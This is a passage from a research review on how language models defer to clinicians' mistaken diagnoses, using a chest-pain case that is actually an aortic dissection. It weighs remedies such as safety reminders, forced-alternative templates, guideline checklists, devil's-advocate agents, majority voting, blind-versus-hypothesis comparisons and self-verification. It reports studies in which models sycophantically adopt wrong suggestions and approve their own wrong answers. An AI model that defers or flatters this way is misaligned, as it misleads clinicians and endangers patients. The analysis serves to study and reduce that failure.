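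Short reminders also had a partial benefit in a larger test. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on research led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, in which 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to the three models in the Case Records experiment. But the test covered harmful choices in general rather than suspected diagnoses, and about six in ten of the harmful choices remained.

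### When checking the reasoning backfires

Asking models to check the user's reasoning can make some of them more likely to accept an error in it. The evidence comes from MISP-Bench, a benchmark that Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee described in a 2026 preprint. According to Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), a summary of that preprint, the team tested ten open-weight models under 13 prompt conditions. The models had between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The benchmark has 1,430 medical multiple-choice questions and 294 maths problems.

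The conditions separated a mistaken user's wrong answer from any faulty argument the user might give for it. Instructing the models to first verify the reasoning helped some, had no effect on others, and made four of the ten less accurate.

According to Yesil Science's summary, these four models had too little reasoning capacity to find the flaw, so the extra thinking only gave them more opportunity to justify the user's mistake. The result apparently depended on this capacity rather than the number of parameters. A weak model asked to check the case for a heart attack might write that chest pain and raised troponin both fit, and then become more confident in the diagnosis.

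BiasMedQA supports half of this explanation. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, improved with every remedy, while examples harmed some of the weaker models. But those models had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room for extended reasoning. A safeguard can evidently harm a weak model without such reasoning, perhaps because the model misinterprets the instruction or the extra text interferes with its answer.

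The Case Records experiment provides a closer parallel. Misleading input reduced Claude Opus 4.5's inclusion by about 3.1 points with extended thinking off, 5.2 points with a small thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, and 0.8 points with the largest budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worst with the small budget. A little thinking may be worse than none, as the explanation predicts, though differences of two points could be due to chance.

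Model weakness does not seem to explain every drop in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was a strong model, yet it became less accurate when Manczak and colleagues asked it to remove unsupported assumptions from its answer. Its extended thinking was turned off, so too little reasoning could still be the cause. Asking a model to check its answer may also imply that the answer is wrong, which could lead the model to change a correct one.

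The same summary reports that the findings also held for the much stronger GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no figures. Limited capacity would be a poor explanation if verifying the reasoning also made those models less accurate, but it could still be correct if only the general pattern of deference held.

Another possible cause is that "Verify the reasoning first" makes the model start from the user's argument, whereas a blind question makes it start from the findings. In the chest-pain case, every reason the clinician might give for suspecting a heart attack could be true, but the argument leaves out the difference in blood pressure between the arms. A model that only checks the stated reasons may never consider that difference. A better instruction would be to identify which findings the suspected diagnosis fails to explain.

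Checking is even less useful when the argument depends on an outside source. Some of the false claims Ping and colleagues gave their models cited an invented study in an invented journal. A model without a search tool can't look up the study, so it can only judge whether the citation sounds plausible.

In seven of the benchmark's ten models, a wrong answer and a faulty argument together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. When two causes overlap in this way, a safeguard usually has to deal with both. Yesil Science instead concludes that a safeguard would need to neutralise only one of them, which doesn't follow. Suppose a wrong answer alone lowers a model's score by 20 points, a faulty argument alone lowers it by 15, and both together lower it by 25. Removing the argument still leaves a loss of 20 points, so the safeguard recovers only five.

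In this benchmark too, models adopted the user's wrong answer much more often when it was a common, tempting mistake (78% of the time) than when it was less plausible (39%). A guard that works on obvious errors may therefore fail when the user wrongly suggests a heart attack, a mistake that a competent doctor could make here.

### Is the statement of doubt honest?

A hospital could program its software to add "I am not confident" to every message a clinician sends the model. The sentence would be false whenever the clinician was confident. It's hard to see how this would wrong the model, but the conversation may become part of the patient's record. A colleague or court reading it later would reasonably take the doubt as the clinician's own. The clinician should at least know that the software adds the sentence.

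Standing instructions that describe every user as inexperienced and prone to mistakes have a similar problem. The description is untrue of a consultant with 20 years of practice, who may never see it. It could also change the rest of the answer, for example by making the model explain basic facts at length. Lopez and colleagues did not measure such effects.

Their own, more honest recommendation is that software ask clinicians how certain they are and pass any doubt on to the model. The question would also encourage clinicians to think about their confidence before they read the answer. But it would not protect against a clinician who is confident and wrong. The man's clinician, with a raised troponin result on the screen, might well tick "confident".

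A true statement in the hospital's voice could avoid both problems:

> No test has confirmed the suspected diagnosis. In our last audit, about one in four suspected diagnoses at this stage proved wrong. Judge this one by the findings.

The hospital would have to replace "one in four" with its own figure. A rate of this size is plausible, because it is close to the share of misleading lists in the trial by Everett and colleagues. No published experiment seems to have tested such a statement. Describing the clinician as inexperienced worked, which shows that a safeguard doesn't have to be in the clinician's own words. But that description was much harsher, and a milder one might have less effect.

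A human colleague would soon ignore a disclaimer that came with every message. This shouldn't happen in the same way with a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, because the disclaimer is new to it in each one.

### Would a guard make the model discount good experts?

In theory, an adviser's stated reliability should affect whether a reasoner defers. An ideal reasoner who is 80% sure of dissection switches to heart attack if the adviser suggesting it is right 90% of the time, but not if the adviser is right 70% of the time. If software makes the 90% adviser sound only 70% reliable, the reasoner keeps the wrong diagnosis whenever that adviser is correct.

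A safeguard that describes the user as inexperienced could also cause the error Zhu and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet 5, which became less accurate when a medical student gave it the right answer.

The Case Records experiment found no such loss, probably because the experts supplied a list of possibilities. A model can recognise a good idea in a list even if it gives little weight to the clinician's judgement. If the list includes aortic dissection, the model only has to recognise that dissection explains the difference in blood pressure.

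Lopez and colleagues made this easier by excluding cases whose written presentation lacked the information needed to reach the diagnosis, so the models could always check the expert's idea against the findings. In a real consultation, an expert's opinion may rest on information that nobody wrote down. A model told to distrust the clinician cannot recover that information, and these results don't show how much accuracy it would lose.

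Clinicians can reduce the risk by reporting the observation behind their opinion, such as a heart tracing with the typical pattern of a blocked artery. An instruction to rely on the findings gives the model no reason to ignore the tracing. The model should still weigh the tracing against the blood pressure readings, because a torn aorta can also block an artery that supplies the heart.

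## Requiring the model to argue for alternatives

Guard prompts, such as a warning that names a bias, are meant to change how much the model trusts the clinician. A forced-alternatives instruction instead requires the model to complete four steps before it comments on the clinician's hypothesis. The model must list competing diagnoses, give the evidence against the favourite, name the dangerous condition that must not be missed, and state the test that would distinguish that condition from the favourite.

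The order matters because a model that opens with "Yes, this fits a heart attack" will probably go on to defend that answer. It is less likely to give an unqualified yes after writing a paragraph about findings that a heart attack doesn't explain. This control is incomplete because the hypothesis stays in the prompt and can affect which alternatives the model picks, and a reasoning model may reach a verdict before it writes the first visible step.

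### A template for the chest-pain case

A clinician who has already named the heart attack could send this:

> A man has sudden, tearing chest pain, different blood pressures in his two arms and a slightly raised troponin. I suspect a heart attack. Do not confirm or reject this until you have completed steps 1 to 5. (1) List three to five other diagnoses that could explain these findings. (2) List every finding that a heart attack does not explain or that counts against it. (3) For each alternative, list the findings you would expect if it were true, and mark each one as present, absent or not recorded. (4) Name the most dangerous alternative that the findings do not rule out. (5) Name the test that would best distinguish it from a heart attack, and say what each result would mean. (6) Rank all the diagnoses, including mine, and name the finding that decided the order.

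Step 2 should lead the model to the dissection. Chest pain and a raised troponin fit both diagnoses, but a model that has to explain the unequal blood pressures will probably suggest a torn aorta, because the tear can narrow the artery to one arm. The answer to step 5 is then a CT scan of the aorta with injected dye, done before anyone gives blood thinners.

Step 3 is useful when the record is incomplete. If nobody had measured blood pressure in the second arm, the model could still list unequal pressures as an expected finding in a dissection and mark them "not recorded". A nurse could then take the missing reading in a minute.

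The published evidence covers the parts of this template one at a time, mostly on ordinary cases in which no clinician had suggested anything.

### A required list is weak protection

The simplest variant only requires the model to list several diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues required three to seven in their Case Records experiment, and the models still performed worse when given misleading input. The experiment had no run that asked for a single diagnosis, so the losses might have been larger without the list. But a model can easily fill a seven-item list with the clinician's own ideas.

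The benefit also depends on whether the model can produce the right alternative diagnosis. The seven models tested by Fang and colleagues averaged 76.9% accuracy when given answer options and 57.0% on the same cases without them. Some of that gap comes from guessing and elimination, because the right answer was always among the options. Even so, it suggests that models can often recognise a diagnosis that they fail to produce unaided. A checklist prepared in advance can supply alternatives that a template would leave the model to produce itself.

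### Reasoning from the disease back to the findings

Step 3 of the template reverses the usual direction of diagnosis. *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Dual-Inf, a system built around this idea. One model proposes diagnoses from the patient's findings. A second lists the typical signs and symptoms of each diagnosis. A third compares these with the patient's notes and removes diagnoses that look doubtful. The first model then reconsiders the doubtful ones, and the cycle can run up to five times.

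For the man with chest pain, the second model would write that a heart attack typically causes pressing chest pain, changes on the heart tracing and a raised troponin. For dissection, it would list findings such as tearing pain and unequal blood pressures. The comparison then shows which findings each diagnosis leaves unexplained. This design could also limit deference, because the model recalling a disease's symptoms does not need to see the clinician's opinion.

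The test set consisted of 570 short notes from medical exercises, ten of which the team set aside for developing prompts. Physicians had written a differential for each note, with 4.6 diagnoses on average. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf reached an accuracy of 0.533 against these lists, compared with about 0.44 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.472 for a version that combined several reasoning attempts. The notes contained no clinician's hypothesis, so the gain of six to nine percentage points does not directly measure resistance to a wrong one.

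The explanations also improved but remained incomplete. In a review of 100 faulty outputs per method, factual errors fell from 17 with the combined attempts to about eight with Dual-Inf, but explanations that lacked at least two pieces of evidence fell only from 89 to 76. Even one missing piece can cause harm if it is, for example, the blood pressure in the second arm.

Two features of the design call for caution in an emergency department. The second model relies on its own medical knowledge, so any error in that knowledge is treated as a reference standard in the comparison. The third model improves accuracy by deleting doubtful diagnoses, but a rare condition that could kill the patient within hours should not be deleted just because it is doubtful. A clinical version would need a rule that keeps dangerous diagnoses on the list until a finding or test excludes them.

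### Checklists written for each disease

Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, stored medical knowledge outside the model. They used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of nearly every lung disease, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the typical picture, the findings for and against the disease, the conditions that mimic it, the essential tests, and the criteria for closing the case. When a model proposes a disease, a checking program built on a language model goes through that disease's profile and marks each item as satisfied, unresolved or violated. The program can add a missing mimic or test, but it may remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it.

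A profile for heart attack would presumably list aortic dissection as a mimic and unequal blood pressures between the arms as a finding against heart attack. VeriDx treats missing information as unresolved rather than negative, so a record with only one blood pressure reading would fail the check.

Cao and Chen tested the system on 188 difficult real lung cases. The models received each case in three stages and saw only the results of tests they had ordered, so a missed alternative could also cost them the evidence for it. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against specialists' annotations. For GPT-5.5, the average scores were:

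| What the judge scored | No checks | Diagnoses checked | Tests checked | Both checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the differential | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Planning tests | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The final diagnosis score improved by a similar amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.59 to 0.71) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.60 to 0.70). This score is also the fairest measure, because the judge rewarded the first two stages for containing the diagnoses and tests that specialists required, and a guideline checklist naturally adds many of those. The figures support the template's requirement for both a competing diagnosis and a test to distinguish between the diagnoses, since checking only one produced well under half of the gain for GPT-5.5.

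When the researchers removed the disease profiles and kept the rest of the system, GPT-5.5's final diagnosis score was 0.62, almost the same as with no checks. The specific medical content in those profiles seems to have produced most of the benefit, and a general request to consider alternatives does not include it.

None of the 188 cases used to test VeriDx included a wrong diagnosis suggested by a clinician, a gap it shares with Dual-Inf. In principle, its checks should work whoever proposed the disease. But a language model does the checking and could also defer to a consultant, so its input should not show who proposed each diagnosis.

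### A second model assigned to object

A hospital could also assign a second copy of the model to argue against the leading diagnosis. This looked very promising in an early simulation, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in which copies of GPT-4 Turbo discussed 16 cases that doctors had misdiagnosed because of a cognitive bias. A "junior resident" gave a first diagnosis and a second resident acted as devil's advocate. In the best version, a "senior doctor" also pointed out biases and kept the group from settling on a diagnosis too early. A recorder summarised the result.

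The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, five for each case. After the discussion, the right diagnosis was among the top two in 61 runs (76%). With the devil's advocate but not the senior doctor, the figure was 64%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 16 cases. Three doctors who read the same cases had the right diagnosis on their lists 48% of the time.

The improvement from 0% to 76% is much less impressive than it looks. The team had instructed the first resident to make swift assumptions and welcome feedback, so the starting point was artificially low and the resident was easy to persuade. The final score allowed two diagnoses instead of one. Every version included the devil's advocate, so the study could not isolate its effect. And because every first answer was wrong, the study could not test whether the devil's advocate would talk the resident out of correct answers,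 which is a real risk for models as easily persuaded as GPT-4o.

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong suggestions in a system of five copies of GPT-4.1. One copy, the "doctor", interviewed a second, the "patient", for ten turns. The doctor could order tests from a third copy and then consult a fourth, the "specialist", for up to five turns. The fifth copy played a human who interrupted with advice just after the doctor's working diagnosis shifted sharply. The advice pointed to a medical field or subcategory, which is milder than naming a diagnosis.

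In the main comparison, accuracy was 50% without advice, 56% with correct advice and 60% with correct advice plus reasons. Wrong advice lowered it to 48%, with or without reasons. If this comparison used 50 cases, as the team's related tests did, that two-point drop is one patient.

In a smaller test on 25 cases, wrong advice during the patient interview reduced the share of cases with the correct diagnosis in first place from 60% to 32%, even though the doctor could still consult the specialist afterwards. That drop is far larger than the maximum loss of 6% in the paper's summary. The share with the correct diagnosis somewhere in the top five stayed at 72%, so the wrong advice mostly moved the right diagnosis down the list. The drop comes from only seven patients, and the specialist's job was to help, not to object. Still, the result is a warning that a second copy of the model doesn't automatically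 undo the influence of a wrong suggestion on the first.

After wrong advice, the doctor agent also ordered more tests and disagreed more often with the specialist. After correct advice, it was more likely to settle early and sometimes skipped the specialist. More disagreement between agents could therefore be a sign that the advice was wrong, but agreement may only mean that the discussion was short.

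Another problem is that the number of people who support a diagnosis influences models, even without new evidence. Fang and colleagues gave seven models written panels in which one to four of five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis and the rest supported a wrong one. The panels added no clinical findings, yet accuracy rose with each additional clinician who supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority still favored the same diagnosis. Giving weight to the number of supporters is reasonable when five doctors judge independently. But five copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. An objector should have to cite a clinical finding, and the model that gives the final answer should see that finding without a count of who agreed.

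### When an instruction to look wider fails

The clearest example is *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), in which six models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions. The models could ask 20 questions and then had to name every condition from a list of candidates. The prompt included a warning that several diseases might be present and the instruction "Do not stop investigating after finding one likely diagnosis".

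No model named exactly the correct set of conditions in more than 10% of the interviews. This measure is strict, because one missing or extra condition counts as a failure. In a more informative controlled experiment with GPT-5.6, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the interview opened with findings from one of them. GPT-5.6 identified that condition about twice as often as the other, and its most common final answer included the first and left out the second.

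Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to the full 20 questions, its working list for patients with two conditions contained only 1.3 correct diagnoses on average, and the extra questions had mostly added wrong ones. Missing information wasn't the main cause. Given the complete record for a set of respiratory cases with two conditions, GPT-5.6 named the exact pair only 26% of the time. A simple statistical classifier did so 79% of the time, although it had the advantage of training on patients from the same generator.

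A specific clue worked better than the general instruction. When two of the opening symptoms fitted both conditions instead of only the first, GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%. This supports a template that requires the model to account for each finding. Putting the unequal blood pressures at the start of the message, before the troponin, may also help, though nobody tested that on a case like this one.

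CLIMB had no otherwise identical run without the instruction, so it doesn't prove that the instruction was useless. Its task also differs from the usual differential, because its patients had several diseases, while the man with chest pain has one disease and several possible explanations. No clinician suggested a diagnosis in CLIMB, so the models anchored on the opening findings alone. A clinician's stated hypothesis would presumably strengthen this anchoring when it matches those findings.

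Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found a similar weakness when they tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases, again without a clinician's suggestion. The models had to request information one item at a time over three rounds. Average scores were 66.6% for the diagnosis and 43.6% for reasoning about the differential, which was the weakest component in all 32 models. Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the third round.

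The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. Among the 17 models whose full reasoning the team could score, 91% of the samples passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but only 56.4% for overall accuracy. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56), so Braitsch and colleagues go too far in describing reasoning quality as decoupled from accuracy. Still, a fluent paragraph about dissection is poor evidence that the model gave dissection a fair chance. The clinician can learn more by checking whether the paragraph mentions the unequal blood pressures.

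### Why 21 models failed most differentials

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in JAMA Network Open, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their failure rate on differential diagnosis was often above 80%. But according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

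The scoring explains much of this contrast. Each question had several options, and more than one could be correct. The models answered in free text, and medical students matched the answers to the options. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten diagnoses as options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10), so its failure rate is about 80%.

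The gap is much smaller in the study's accuracy scores, which evidently give credit for partly correct answers. All the models had overall accuracy between 81% and 90%, and differentials scored roughly 21 points below final diagnoses. That is still a clear weakness, but it is very different from producing nothing useful in four out of five cases.

Final diagnosis was also an easier task, because by then the models had seen the examination and test results and fewer answers could be correct. The team had left optional reasoning modes off, which probably lowered the newer models' scores.

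Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". A failure rate cannot establish this, because it counts lists that are too long as failures along with lists that are too short. In their lung cases, Cao and Chen saw models often expand the differential too far and then fail to narrow it. An instruction to list more alternatives would help a model that settles on one answer too early, but it would worsen the problem Cao and Chen saw.

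In an interview for Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, said that the models still cannot reason with limited information as a doctor can. But no doctors took the test, and the paper warns against such comparisons. The test also included no wrong suggestions from clinicians. The study suggests that a model asked for alternatives may omit an important one or add several poor ones even when nobody has tried to influence it.

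### What longer lists cost

Each extra diagnosis encourages doctors to order another test. Succi gave the example of a stroke patient who waits another hour while the model works through possibilities that should never have been on the list. Suppose one in 500 patients with chest pain has a dissection. If the template mentions dissection every time and doctors respond by scanning everyone, 499 patients receive radiation and injected dye unnecessarily, and the queue for the scanner delays the one who needs it.

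The template should therefore start with the easiest observation that can distinguish the diagnoses, which here is blood pressure in both arms. A clear difference between the arms justifies the scan. Equal pressures don't exclude a dissection, so a patient with sudden, tearing pain may still need the scan, but many other patients won't.

Longer lists also take longer to read and make the useful item easier to miss. In Li and colleagues' test, telling GPT-4.1-mini to include dangerous conditions more than doubled the length of its lists. In CLIMB's interviews, only about 35% of the conditions the models named were correct. A clinician who has to dismiss two wrong suggestions for every right one will probably start to skim, especially if the same dangerous diseases appear in every answer.

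A model can also satisfy the template with token alternatives. It might list muscle strain, indigestion and anxiety, find a reason against each, and then confirm the heart attack. Such a list looks like careful reasoning and may make the clinician more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Step 4 makes this harder by asking for a dangerous alternative, but the model could still name pulmonary embolism and never mention the aorta.

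In practice, an alternative is worth arguing for if it would change the next test or treatment. Suspected dissection would, because the patient needs a scan first and no blood thinners until the result is known. Suggesting muscle strain would not change the plan for a patient whose raised troponin already needs an explanation. To check whether the template changes plans or only makes answers longer, a hospital could run the same past cases with and without it and count how often the first test or treatment changed, and how often the change was right.

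## Repeated sampling, self-checking and longer reasoning

A hospital can also leave the clinician's message unchanged and use more computation to answer it. Software can run the case several times and keep the answers that recur, or compare answers given with and without the clinician's hypothesis. It can also have the model check its answer, or reason for longer before giving one.

### Keeping only what recurs

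Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message about the man with chest pain can produce a different differential each time. A method called self-consistency sends the same message several times, each in a new conversation, and keeps the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early example in which choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

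Differentials are harder to tally than numerical answers because two answers may use different names for the same disease. *EvidenceRL* (2026) addresses this by collecting ten answers with five diagnoses each, grouping names that mean nearly the same thing, and ranking each group by how many answers contain it. The group's average position in those answers breaks ties.

A majority filter is stricter and keeps only what appears in more than half of the answers. Suppose the clinician proposes blood thinners and the model repeats that step in 30% of its answers. In five independent runs, the step survives if it appears in three, four or five of them:

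10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If the model repeats the step in 70% of its answers, the same sum gives 0.84. More runs make the contrast sharper:

| Share of single answers that contain the step | Chance it survives five runs | Chance it survives 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

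Taking a majority vote across repeated runs removes a model's occasional errors but makes its systematic ones more consistent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of runs grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which the model is wrong more than half the time.

Deference is likely to cause systematic errors, because every run includes the same sentence from the clinician. A vote across runs can pick the right diagnosis even when most answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the right diagnosis is dissection and, without the clinician's sentence, the model puts it first in 40% of its answers and spreads the rest over heart attack, pulmonary embolism and an inflamed heart lining. Dissection wins the vote. If the clinician's sentence moves enough answers to heart attack, heart attack wins instead, and the clinician sees what looks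 like a consensus.

GPT-4o's answers to real clinicians' notes include an example of each kind. When the notes missed the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o still included it in 77.5% of its answers on one case and 2.2% on another. If those rates applied to every note, a majority vote of five answers would keep the correct diagnosis in 92% of votes on the first case and in about one in 10,000 on the second.

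Strong agreement among a model's answers also does not show that it is safe to take a vote among them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that agreement among a few answers did not reveal which questions would benefit from voting. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote, and Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of those people. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served group of voters.

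Polling different models is an alternative, but they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy on legal questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Showing medical models the clinician's hypothesis would add another possible source of shared error.

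### The majority filter on harmful next steps

Lopez and colleagues applied a majority filter to the harmful next steps in their Case Records experiment. They had already run every case 20 times with the misleading input, so they only had to count how often each step recurred. These are the average percentages of harmful steps across all 21 configurations:

| Potential harm | Echoed in at least one of 20 answers | Echoed in more than half, so kept by the filter |
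|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4 | 21.8 |
| Moderate | 54.6 | 23.0 |
| Severe | 41.0 | 9.7 |
| Death | 32.1 | 5.3 |

In ten configurations, no potentially fatal step remained after filtering. The filter was much less effective for the two most compliant models. GPT-4o still repeated eight of the 27 potentially fatal steps (29.6%), and Llama 3.3 70B repeated nine (33.3%).

The table exaggerates the benefit for a clinician who would otherwise ask once. A step that appears in only 5% of answers has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers, so the first column is much higher than the rate in a single answer. The published figures only narrow that rate to an average of between 14% and 40% of the mild steps and between 4% and 19% of the potentially fatal ones. The filtered figures, 21.8% and 5.3%, are within those ranges. The filter probably helped most models, but these numbers don't rule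 out that it made no difference on average, or even did slight harm.

To measure how many helpful steps the filter removes, the researchers applied it to 214 such steps from the expert input. On average it kept 73.1% and removed 20.5%, and the models had never repeated the other 6.4%. GPT-4o kept 95.8% of the helpful steps, while the Gemini models kept between 51.4% and 55.1%. This difference mostly reflects how much each model copies. The loss matters less than it seems, because the clinician had already written those steps down. A more useful test would count the good suggestions that only the model made, which the study did not report.

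Lopez and colleagues did not apply the filter to diagnoses, and doing so could be a serious mistake for dangerous ones. Suppose the misled model mentions aortic dissection in 30% of its answers. Requiring a majority of five answers would remove it 84% of the time. Keeping any dangerous diagnosis mentioned even once would show it to the clinician 83% of the time. The test on Colombian law also suggests that minority answers are worth seeing, because at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. It would make sense to require a majority for treatments and a single mention for dangerous diagnoses, although the lists would be longer.

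### Comparing answers with and without the hypothesis

A more specific check is for the software to send the findings alone in one conversation and the findings plus the clinician's hypothesis in another, then flag any change in the leading diagnosis. If the model ranks dissection first when given only the findings, but heart attack first when told that the clinician suspects one, the clinician learns that the model probably agreed because of the stated hypothesis.

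Researchers already use this comparison to define sycophancy. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), a model first answers a neutral question about everyday advice. The user then asks again, stating a preference for the opposite answer, and a reversal counts as sycophancy. This is a sound test for questions that have no right answer, where the user's preference adds no information. A clinician's opinion does add information, so a model that changes its diagnosis after hearing it may be correcting an error.

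Some changes in a model's leading diagnosis have nothing to do with the clinician. A model that puts dissection first in 90% of its answers and heart attack first in the other 10%, whatever the clinician says, will give two different leading diagnoses in 18% of paired runs. Taking the majority of five runs on each side cuts these false alarms to about 2%. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) took another precaution with multiple-choice questions, counting a changed answer as sycophancy only if the model had first answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped.

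Even a repeatable change shows only that the hypothesis influenced the answer. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar experiment with clinical findings, in which researchers removed one suspicious kind of evidence from a case and rescored the same diagnoses. Removing a misleading cue could change the top diagnosis, but removing skin findings from a case of lupus weakened support for the correct diagnosis, because a rash is a real sign of lupus. When a case is flagged, the clinician should look for the finding that distinguishes the two diagnoses.

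An unchanged answer proves less, because the model may make the same mistake with or without the clinician's hypothesis. The hypothesis may also distort the list below the leading diagnosis. If the blind answer is "heart attack, dissection, pulmonary embolism" and the answer given with the hypothesis is "heart attack, pulmonary embolism, inflamed heart lining", the leading diagnosis is the same but dissection is missing. The software should therefore also flag any dangerous diagnosis that appears only in the blind answer.

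No published study seems to have tested how many diagnostic errors this check would catch in consultations with clinicians. In the closest test, Manoranjan and colleagues recorded nine models' differentials before and after a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis. The leading diagnosis changed in 42.7% of conversations, to the patient's belief in 23.2% and to a third diagnosis in 19.5%. When the patient expressed mild doubt and named no disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0%.

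Those results suggest flagging two kinds of change separately. A move to the clinician's diagnosis is a sign of deference, while a move to a third diagnosis may only mean that the model is unstable or reacts to any disagreement. For example, when the patient suggested a disease close to the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's suggestion in only 15.7%. These models saw their earlier answers and faced three rounds of pressure, so two separate conversations would probably give lower rates.

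The Case Records data would allow a better test, because every configuration answered every case 20 times both ways. Researchers could count how often a changed leading diagnosis went with an error and how often with a correction.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Asking a model "Are you sure?", the simplest form of self-checking, seems to do more harm than good. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones. A formal verification step is not necessarily better, since the verify-first instruction in MISP-Bench made four of ten models less accurate.

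*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed medical evidence, testing six small open-weight models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then received the image, the question and its answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. Nobody suggested a diagnosis, so the test measures how well a model catches its own mistakes.

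The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Across their correct and wrong answers, 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models, with the source hidden. Its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. The analysis adjusted for some models accepting more answers and some producing more convincing mistakes.

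Two plausible remedies failed. To test whether the models were ignoring the image, the researchers replaced it with a similar one. After the swap, 66.4% of the wrong acceptances and 70.4% of the right ones remained, so knowing whether a model had used the image helped little in telling good answers from bad. The researchers then hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

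This second result also applies to blind consultation. If a model misses the dissection when nobody has mentioned a heart attack, it will often miss it again when asked in a new conversation.

When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the question set, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and were judged correct by the model.

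Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, replaces the general question "Is this right?" with a narrow one. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted. The model first solves the problem again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, the software uses the difference to write a neutral question about what the image shows. The model answers that question in a new conversation, without seeing either earlier answer. It then decides which of the two the recorded observation supports, and the original answer stands only if it is the one supported.

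For the man with chest pain, the candidates would be heart attack and dissection, and the neutral question might be "Are the blood pressures in the two arms different?" A model answering this from the record, without being shown a diagnosis, has no reason to dismiss a difference. Nobody has tested this version on written cases, and it would fail if both attempts produced "heart attack", because there would be no disagreement to examine.

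MirageCheck made the models accept far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer correct ones. Averaged over the five question sets, they accepted 39.5% of wrong answers with MirageCheck, compared with 72.9% in ordinary checking and 58.9% with the best competing method. (Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 14.6 points over that competitor, although these averages differ by 19.4.) Acceptance of correct answers fell from about 84% to 62%, as calculated from the same averages. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers and is 50% for random guessing, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%. In the five-round test, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, so it prevented the decline without improving the answers.

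Larger models may check themselves better, but these results give a hospital little reason to treat a model's approval of its own diagnosis as evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Clinicians would also soon ignore a safeguard that rejects 38% of correct answers.

### Letting the model reason for longer

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers let users set how much. More reasoning gives the model room to notice a finding that the clinician's hypothesis leaves unexplained. In the Case Records experiment, GPT-5 lost less accuracy to misleading input at each higher setting (inclusion in percent, with small differences due to rounding):

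| GPT-5 setting | Alone | Misled | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 75.5 | 65.1 | 10.4 |
| Minimal | 75.1 | 69.6 | 5.5 |
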